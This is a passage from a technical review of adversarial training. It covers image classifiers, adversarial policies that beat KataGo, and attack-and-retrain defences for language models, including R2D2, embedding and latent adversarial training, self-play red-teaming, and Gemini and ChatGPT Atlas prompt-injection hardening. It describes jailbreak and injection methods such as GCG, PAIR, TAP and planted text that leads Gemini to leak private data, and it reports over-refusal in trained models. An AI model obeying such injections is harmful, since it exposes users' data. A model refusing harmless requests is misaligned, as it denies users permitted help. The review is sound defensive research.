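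*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random choice among classifiers is at least as robust as the worst of them, a guarantee that does not hold for ensembles that add up their members' outputs. The guarantee is weak here because the second network had only ordinary training on stale attacks. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that another randomized defence, which adds noise to the input, does not need randomness at prediction time. Drawing several noise patterns in advance and taking a majority vote gives a deterministic classifier that performs about as well.

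Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides can randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) addresses that question.

### Taking turns can miss an equilibrium that exists

Balcan and Pukdee study a game that does have an equilibrium in fixed strategies. As in ordinary adversarial training, their attacker faces no penalty for perturbing inputs and perturbs every one, even when this doesn't change the prediction. The classifier is linear, and its loss includes a penalty on large weights. Each feature has an average of μ for one class and −μ for the other, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if μ is no larger than the attacker's budget ε, because the attacker can then push the feature's average to zero or beyond.

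Suppose μ is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and the classifier gives this feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 for the positive class and raises it by 0.02 for the negative class. The positive class now averages −0.01 and the negative class 0.01, so the feature predicts the label backwards. When the trainer fits the classifier to the attacked data, the weight becomes negative. The attacker then reverses direction, the positive class's average becomes 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. The two-feature example at the start has the same cycle, but Balcan and Pukdee prove it for a whole family of data distributions. The weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features, each with bounded variance and an average below ε/2, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

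At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its average, here 0.01. The feature then carries no information, the trainer gives it zero weight, and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. Every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier. The equilibrium attack uses less than the full budget, because a full-budget attack would overshoot and make the feature useful again.

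A trainer can also find this classifier by minimizing the worst-case loss directly. For a linear model, this loss has a formula, as Goodfellow's group had shown for logistic regression, so the trainer can account for how the attack changes with the weights. Balcan and Pukdee compared direct minimization with alternating training on simulated data with about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimization gave 70% for both.

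They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s at a budget of 64 on the 0–255 scale, with five weight updates per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was around 80% with direct minimization and 20% with alternating training. The gap depended on the number of updates per attack. With one, the two methods were about equally robust. Alternating training's robust accuracy fell by 10 points with two updates and by almost 20 with three.

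This is expected, because by Danskin's theorem the first update after a fresh attack is the same in both methods, but from the second update on, alternating training uses a stale attack. PGD training normally makes only one update per attack, so the non-convergence result applies more to training that reuses attacks for too long than to the standard loop. There is also no formula for the worst attack on a neural network, and Balcan and Pukdee leave neural networks to future work.

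### Should the attacker maximize the loss?

The objective treats the attacker's gain as the trainer's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake. The trainer aims to reduce the number of errors and the attacker to increase it, but an error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so trainers replace it with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. This loss is large whenever the classifier is wrong, so making it small also limits the errors. But an attacker who makes it large may not cause an error, because the loss can also be large when the classifier is right.

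Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations in a problem with ten classes. With the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 11%, another class 9% and the remaining eight 10% each, so the prediction is still correct and the cross-entropy loss is 2.2. With the second, the network gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.7. An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

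Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize the margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If the largest margin within the budget is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it isn't, no adversarial example exists. This is true for any classifier, provided the search finds the true maximum. The attack closely resembles Gowal's MultiTargeted, whose guarantee covered only linear classifiers. The trainer still minimizes cross-entropy on the attacked images, so the two players now have different objectives.

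The experiments used 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and "last" is the checkpoint from the end of training.

| Training | Clean, best | PGD, 40 steps, best | PGD, 40 steps, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
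| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Robust overfitting almost disappeared with BETA. Its best checkpoints were no more robust than those from PGD training with the same number of steps, but their clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. The 20-step version did better, but it was not compared with 20-step PGD training. BETA also takes far more computation, because its nine ten-step searches need 90 gradients per CIFAR-10 image, while ten-step PGD needs ten.

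Robey and colleagues take the absence of robust overfitting as evidence that the wrong attack objective had caused it. This is probably not the full explanation, because Wang's experiments with generated images also removed robust overfitting while the attacker kept maximizing a smooth loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the non-zero-sum argument.

When used to test trained networks, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. The targeted version of Auto-PGD did at least as well on all nine with the same number of steps. So the argument explains why attacking one class at a time works well, but BETA finds no errors that existing attacks miss.

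### A trained attacker: the Go program KataGo

Some image defences train the attacker as well as the classifier. In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a second network to choose the attack's settings as the classifier changes. Haldar and Song analyse a game in which the attacker is itself a network that outputs the perturbation. They prove convergence as the amount of training data grows, but do not establish whether the alternating training loop converges.

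Go offers a more demanding test, because a trained attacker can develop a strategy over a whole game. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, learned by playing against itself. It picks each move with a tree search, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although amateurs can easily beat the attacker.

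KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.1% of self-play games from positions that contained the exploit. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page by the attack's inventors, the May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the new network, after which the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring, but at the side of the board instead of the corner.

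In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained two new attackers that beat KataGo's December 2023 network. One captured rings of stones, and the other got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Wu added positions from both to the training data, and by May 2024 their win rates had fallen from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. A newly trained ring attacker then won 75% of games against the May 2024 network.

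Tseng and colleagues also ran their own loop, starting from the 2022 network:

1. Train the program further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stop improving.
2. Freeze the program and train the attacker further against it, until the attacker wins most games or uses up its compute.
3. Repeat, for nine rounds in all.

Each version of the program soon beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the earlier attackers, probably because its training data included games from every previous round. But the ninth-round attacker won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

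The next table gives the main results. The last column compares the total compute used to train the attacker, including the earlier versions it started from, with the total used to train the program.

| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 network | Ring attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
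| December 2023 network | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | Two-stone attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 network | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | First outside attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second outside attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |

The two outside attackers had never played the intermediate versions of the program. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5% of games, and training them further hardly helped. So the nine rounds did make the program harder to beat when it searched more. They also made it weaker at ordinary Go, where the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against it with equal search.

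Tseng and colleagues think the attackers of rounds five, six and eight did badly because they got stuck during training, not because the defence had improved. Their evidence is that the ninth attacker beat every earlier version of the program. Changing the network design did not remove the weakness either. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, and a ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

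### What carries over to image classifiers

In both fields, defending against a fixed attack is easy, but success is little evidence that the defense will stop the next one. KataGo's wins against the original attacker resemble the retrained CIFAR-10 classifier's success on old DeepFool images. The stuck attackers are similar to attacks that fail because of gradient masking.

Both loops use most of their compute on attacks. In the Go loop, the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) and the defence 282, a ratio of 18 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for seven-step PGD training. The image loop regenerates its attacks far more often, tens of thousands of times compared with the Go loop's nine rounds. In each Go round, the program trained on a frozen attacker until its results levelled off, which is similar to the conditions under which Balcan and Pukdee's classifiers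 cycled. Old games in its training data protected the Go program, however, and it did not go back to losing to earlier attackers.

The attackers also face different limits. A Go attacker can play any legal move, while an image attacker has to stay within ε of a given picture. PGD training has held up well against years of attacks within that limit, and the failures in Go are not evidence against this robustness. They are more relevant to attacks without a tight limit. The Go attackers succeeded without access to the program's weights or gradients, though they could run its network on positions of their choice.

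Go should in some ways be the easier case for a defender. Every position has a correct outcome, so robustness and playing strength need not conflict, and the program can search longer when a position is difficult. Tseng and colleagues still think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. They suggest finding ways to train varied attackers with less compute, or using methods that maintain a population of strategies. Variety may matter more than the number of rounds, since all nine attackers in their loop found some version of the same ring attack.

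## From 2022: attack-and-retrain loops for language models

Researchers and developers apply the training loop to language models by attacking the model with text and training it to respond safely to the attacks that worked. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work.

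### What changes with text

An attacker using PGD can raise a pixel from 105 to 107 and check whether the loss rises. Text can't be changed in such small steps because it consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ options. The attacker can use gradients to find promising replacements, but has to run the model to test them.

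A good attack therefore takes a lot of computation. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common white-box attack, tries hundreds of token replacements at every step. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) divides jailbreaks into those that search for individual tokens and those that reword whole prompts, and reports that both take a lot of computation to find.

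No simple norm can serve as the perturbation budget for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Some researchers limit the attacker to a fixed number of added tokens, and others set no limit.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. An image has a label, but someone has to read a language model's answer and decide whether it is harmful. People are slow at this, so most studies use a second language model as the judge, which can make mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the scoring rules of earlier papers, changing how many tokens the model generates could alter the measured success rate by up to 30%.

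A language model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, much as Mądry's smallest MNIST networks gave every image the same label. Studies of language models therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### Rounds with human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used people as the attackers. Their system continued short stories, and it was supposed to avoid any sentence in which a character gets hurt. One language model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million weights rejected sentences that it judged to contain an injury. The researchers attacked and retrained only the classifier:

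1. Train a first classifier on 166,210 story excerpts that people have labelled.
2. Pay contractors to write excerpts that contain an injury but that the classifier scores as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
3. Have another language model paraphrase those examples, and keep the paraphrases that still fool the classifier. This gave 12,514 more.
4. Give the contractors a tool that highlights the words with the most influence on the score and suggests replacements. This gave another 4,904.

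They retrained the classifier after each round. Partway through both rounds of human attacks, they also switched to a classifier trained on the examples collected so far, so the later attacks in each round targeted a more up-to-date classifier.

With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last one. Without it, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Members of the research team also attacked the classifiers and found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

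Later classifiers resisted attacks written against earlier ones. Attacks written against the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably there from the start. This pattern is more encouraging than the cycles in Balcan and Pukdee's linear classifiers, where fixing one weakness created another.

The training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary excerpts. In a test set with 2,447 injuries, the first and last classifiers each missed two. The cut-off was strict, rejecting any sentence with a score above about 0.18%, and the last classifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. Refusing that many harmless requests would make a chatbot much less useful, but the rejections hardly affected the stories, because the system could generate another sentence. Raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered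 one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

### A pool of attack prompts

Automated attacks can run far more often than human ones, but GCG is too slow to run from scratch for every batch. According to Mazeika and colleagues, earlier attempts either trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with negative results, or regenerated the attacks four times during training. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as the model changes. Each prompt has a target, the start of the harmful answer the attack is meant to produce.

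1. Pick eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Run five GCG steps on each against the current model, starting from where the last attack on that prompt ended.
3. Update the model to make the harmful target less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. In the same update, train it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

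Szegedy's group also replaced random parts of their pool in 2013, but each example stayed unchanged until it was replaced. R2D2 attacks every prompt again just before the model trains on it, which is closer to ATTA's reuse of stored image perturbations. Mazeika and colleagues say they drew on the free method of Shafahi's group.

With these settings, a prompt comes up about once every 22 updates and stays in the pool for an average of 250 updates. It therefore gets about 55 GCG steps before a reset, whereas a full attack takes several hundred. The run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

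Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion weights. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model against GCG, and 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack they tried, relative to a similar model without it. But the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt. Averaged over all attacks, both Llama models were still more robust than the R2D2 model. In 2016, Bastani's group had similarly found that robustness depended on the attack used in training.

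The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 6.5 for a version of Mistral 7B that its developer had trained to follow instructions. It had also become prone to refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that it refused even "Tell me a story". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly short commands, and it had learned to refuse that style of sentence. It answered requests phrased in other ways, including harmful ones.

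Common benchmarks had missed this because they test the model without its chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that robustness and usefulness should be measured under the same conditions, because otherwise a model can score well on both without being robust and useful at the same time.

### PGD on embeddings and hidden layers

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues attack the embeddings during training and hope that the resulting robustness carries over to text. If E(vᵢ) is the embedding of token i, the attacker replaces it with

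$$E(v_i) + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

and takes ten gradient steps to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. The budget ε is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so no user could type this attack.

Their first method, CAT, trains the model to refuse under this attack instead of giving the harmful answer, and adds ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. To make the harmful answer less likely, R2D2 minimizes −log(1 − p), where p is that answer's probability. This term barely changes once p is small. CAT instead minimizes log p, which keeps falling without limit. For example, reducing p from 1% to 0.01% lowers it from −4.6 to −9.2. CAT therefore needs a cut-off, beyond which further reductions barely change the loss. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's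 term but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. For a harmful prompt x with safe answer y and harmful answer ŷ, it compares the trained model under attack with the original model without an attack:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\text{orig}}(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

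The value of h grows as the trained model shifts from the harmful answer to the safe one. The loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), so training stops increasing h at that point. With β = 0.25, for example, the target is h = 2, where the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one are e² ≈ 7.4 times their original value. This limit keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights on HarmBench's training requests, then tested them on 40 other harmful requests using three text attacks (GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN). CAT lowered the attacks' average success rate against every model. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr 7B trained with CAT, compared with 40% against the R2D2 model. It still often succeeded against two of the other models. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, but with only 40 requests, the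 true success rate could be as high as about 9%. The CAT and CAPO models also refused far fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model.

When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but without the attack that perturbs its embeddings, the model became no more robust. Training with a single attack step gave about the same robustness as ten, with a slightly worse balance between robustness and usefulness. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 suggests that the correlation is based on only about four models, so it is weak evidence that embedding attacks could replace GCG in testing.

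An embedding attack takes 20 forward or backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a whole R2D2 training run takes 299 times as much computation as a CAPO run. But they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, while *HarmBench* reports 500, which would make the ratio about 75.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also run PGD on the model's hidden layers. They argue that ordinary safety training mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, and that an attack inside the model can bring those abilities out more directly than one on its input. For each harmful request, they perturb the internal values at four layers to make a harmful answer more likely, with a separate limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation at each layer. They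 then train the model to refuse despite the perturbation.

Testing with text attacks guards against a problem Goodfellow's group found with hidden-layer attacks, in which a network can make the attack ineffective by increasing its hidden values. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. Refusal training uses the same requests without perturbations, and the last column adds attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

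| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, success rate | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
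| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training without attacks accounts for most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. This differs from Xhonneux's result for Gemma, perhaps because the data and training losses were different. Adding the attacks lowered the success rates further but also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the automated judge sometimes counts harmless answers as successful attacks, so the true rates may be lower.

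Sheshadri's 99.8% for harmless requests may not hold for other models and tests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applied hidden-layer training to two other models and used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. After the training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.4% of these questions, down from 92.4%, and Qwen2.5 7B answered 55.2%, down from 94.8%. Liu's group was testing a rival to its own method and may not have found the best settings. But Sheshadri's group counted refusals by searching for stock phrases in answers to its own requests, so its test may have been too easy.

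### One model as attacker and defender

The methods so far search for each attack separately. Liu and colleagues instead train the attacker, as the Go researchers did, but use the same language model for both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from the rewards they receive:

1. Give the model a seed request, harmful or harmless, and ask it as the attacker to reword the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognize, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
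2. Give only the reworded request to the same model and ask it to respond as the defender. Each role can reason privately before answering.
3. Have a separate judge model decide whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.
4. Reward both roles and update the shared weights.

The rewards for harmful responses and for wrong refusals are separate. If each is worth one point, the totals are as follows:

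| Reworded request | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

On an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that refuses only the harmful requests averages 2. The harmless seeds therefore discourage over-refusal. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the seed's intent, and both roles earn one for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

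Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a refusal always earns zero. If some prompt led to a response with a negative reward, the attacker would use that prompt. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. However, the reward model can be wrong, nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium, and the rewards used in practice differ from those in the proof.

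They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using 26,000 seed requests, half of them harmful. They then tested three of the models with attacks that adapt to each model's responses. Each cell gives the attacks' success rate before and after training.

| Model | X-Teaming (several turns) | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
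| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Self-play roughly halved PAIR's success rate for two of the models, but attackers who could use several turns still succeeded most of the time. The training used single requests and responses, which may explain part of the difference.

Usefulness changed little for the Qwen models. Llama 3.1 8B became more robust, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. It also answered 93.6% of harmless requests worded to look harmful, down from 98.4%. Without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of them.

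When a model is the judge, the defender may learn to score well with that judge without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5 7B with a different judge and scored the result with the original one. Most safety scores improved slightly, which suggests that the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks. The judges for the adaptive attacks also differed from the one used in training.

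### Training on fresh and on fixed attacks

Liu and colleagues also trained the same 14-billion-weight model as a defender only, on a fixed set of attacks. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a controlled comparison between fresh and fixed attacks. "Conversation data" means they also trained the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary requests. The first two columns after the training method show attack success rates on fixed test sets, and the third shows the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered.

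| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, conversation data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, conversation data | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play gave lower attack success rates than fixed attacks, with or without the conversation data. Part of the gain may come from refusing more often, since the self-play models answered harmless requests at a rate two to three percentage points lower. Self-play without conversation data also used about 50% more training samples and took 44–48% longer, so the fresh attacks were not the only difference. On DAN, another set of jailbreaks, the attack success rates with conversation data were almost equal, at 10.6% for self-play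 and 10.4% for fixed attacks.

The test prompts in this comparison were fixed. Liu and colleagues report results against the adaptive attacks only for self-play and the original models, so the experiment does not show how much fresh training attacks help against an attacker who adapts.

They also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. It used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. A changing defender may therefore help by forcing the attacker to vary its methods, as well as by keeping the attacks up to date. In Go, however, each of nine rounds against a changing defender produced a version of the same attack.

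The other studies provide less evidence on whether fresh attacks matter. R2D2 succeeded where training on a fixed set of prompts had failed, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, and Mazeika and colleagues did not compare R2D2 with the same training on a frozen pool of attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues compared training on fresh embedding attacks with training on no attacks, but not with training on stored ones. Ziegler and colleagues did not train a comparison model only on first-round attacks for the same number of rounds.

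### What developers do in products

Google DeepMind has published a detailed account of adversarial training in a commercial model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested whether an attacker could plant text in data that Gemini retrieves and make it send a user's private information to someone else. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, it cost less than $10 to find a highly successful attack. They trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks as follows:

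1. Create varied conversations in which the model uses tools, such as reading email, and has access to made-up private data.
2. Use several automated attacks to produce many thousands of injected instructions that the model obeys.
3. For each successful attack, generate a safe response by adding a warning to the model's prompt. Keep the response only if the model ignores the injection and does what the user asked.
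4. Train the model on the attacked conversations with these safe responses, and add further adversarial training with reinforcement learning.

The safe responses come from the model itself, so they stay close to its normal style and training on them is less likely to make it less useful. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability. They included email in the training data but used the calendar only for testing, to check that the model had not merely learned to protect particular tools.

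They first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks computed on Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Then they computed new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself. The table compares the success rates of attacks computed on each model.

| Task and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
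| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, but TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time on the calendar task. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these adaptive tests. The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. More capable models, for example, can be easier to attack because they follow instructions better, including injected ones.

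On the calendar task, a simple warning in the prompt not to reveal private information reduced attack success more than adversarial training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The warning can also block sharing that the user wants, so it may not suit every product. Shi and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with other defences and do not expect training alone to make a model immune.

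Shi and colleagues also tested other defences for Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 cases, attacks computed on the undefended model worked better than attacks computed with the defence in place. They compare this to gradient masking in image classifiers and, like Tramèr's group, recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

OpenAI describes a training loop with regenerated attacks for the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. When the browser launched in October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said that training had rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, but he also called prompt injection an unsolved problem, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker trained with reinforcement learning. According to ITPro, OpenAI keeps training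 new versions of the agent against its best attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. TechInformed reports that OpenAI released an adversarially trained model after this attacker found a new class of injections.

This resembles R2D2 and self-play more than a fixed training set does, but a product also needs other protection between updates. OpenAI describes safety training as one of several layers of defence. According to Fortune (2025), the company said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it aimed to find and fix new attacks quickly.
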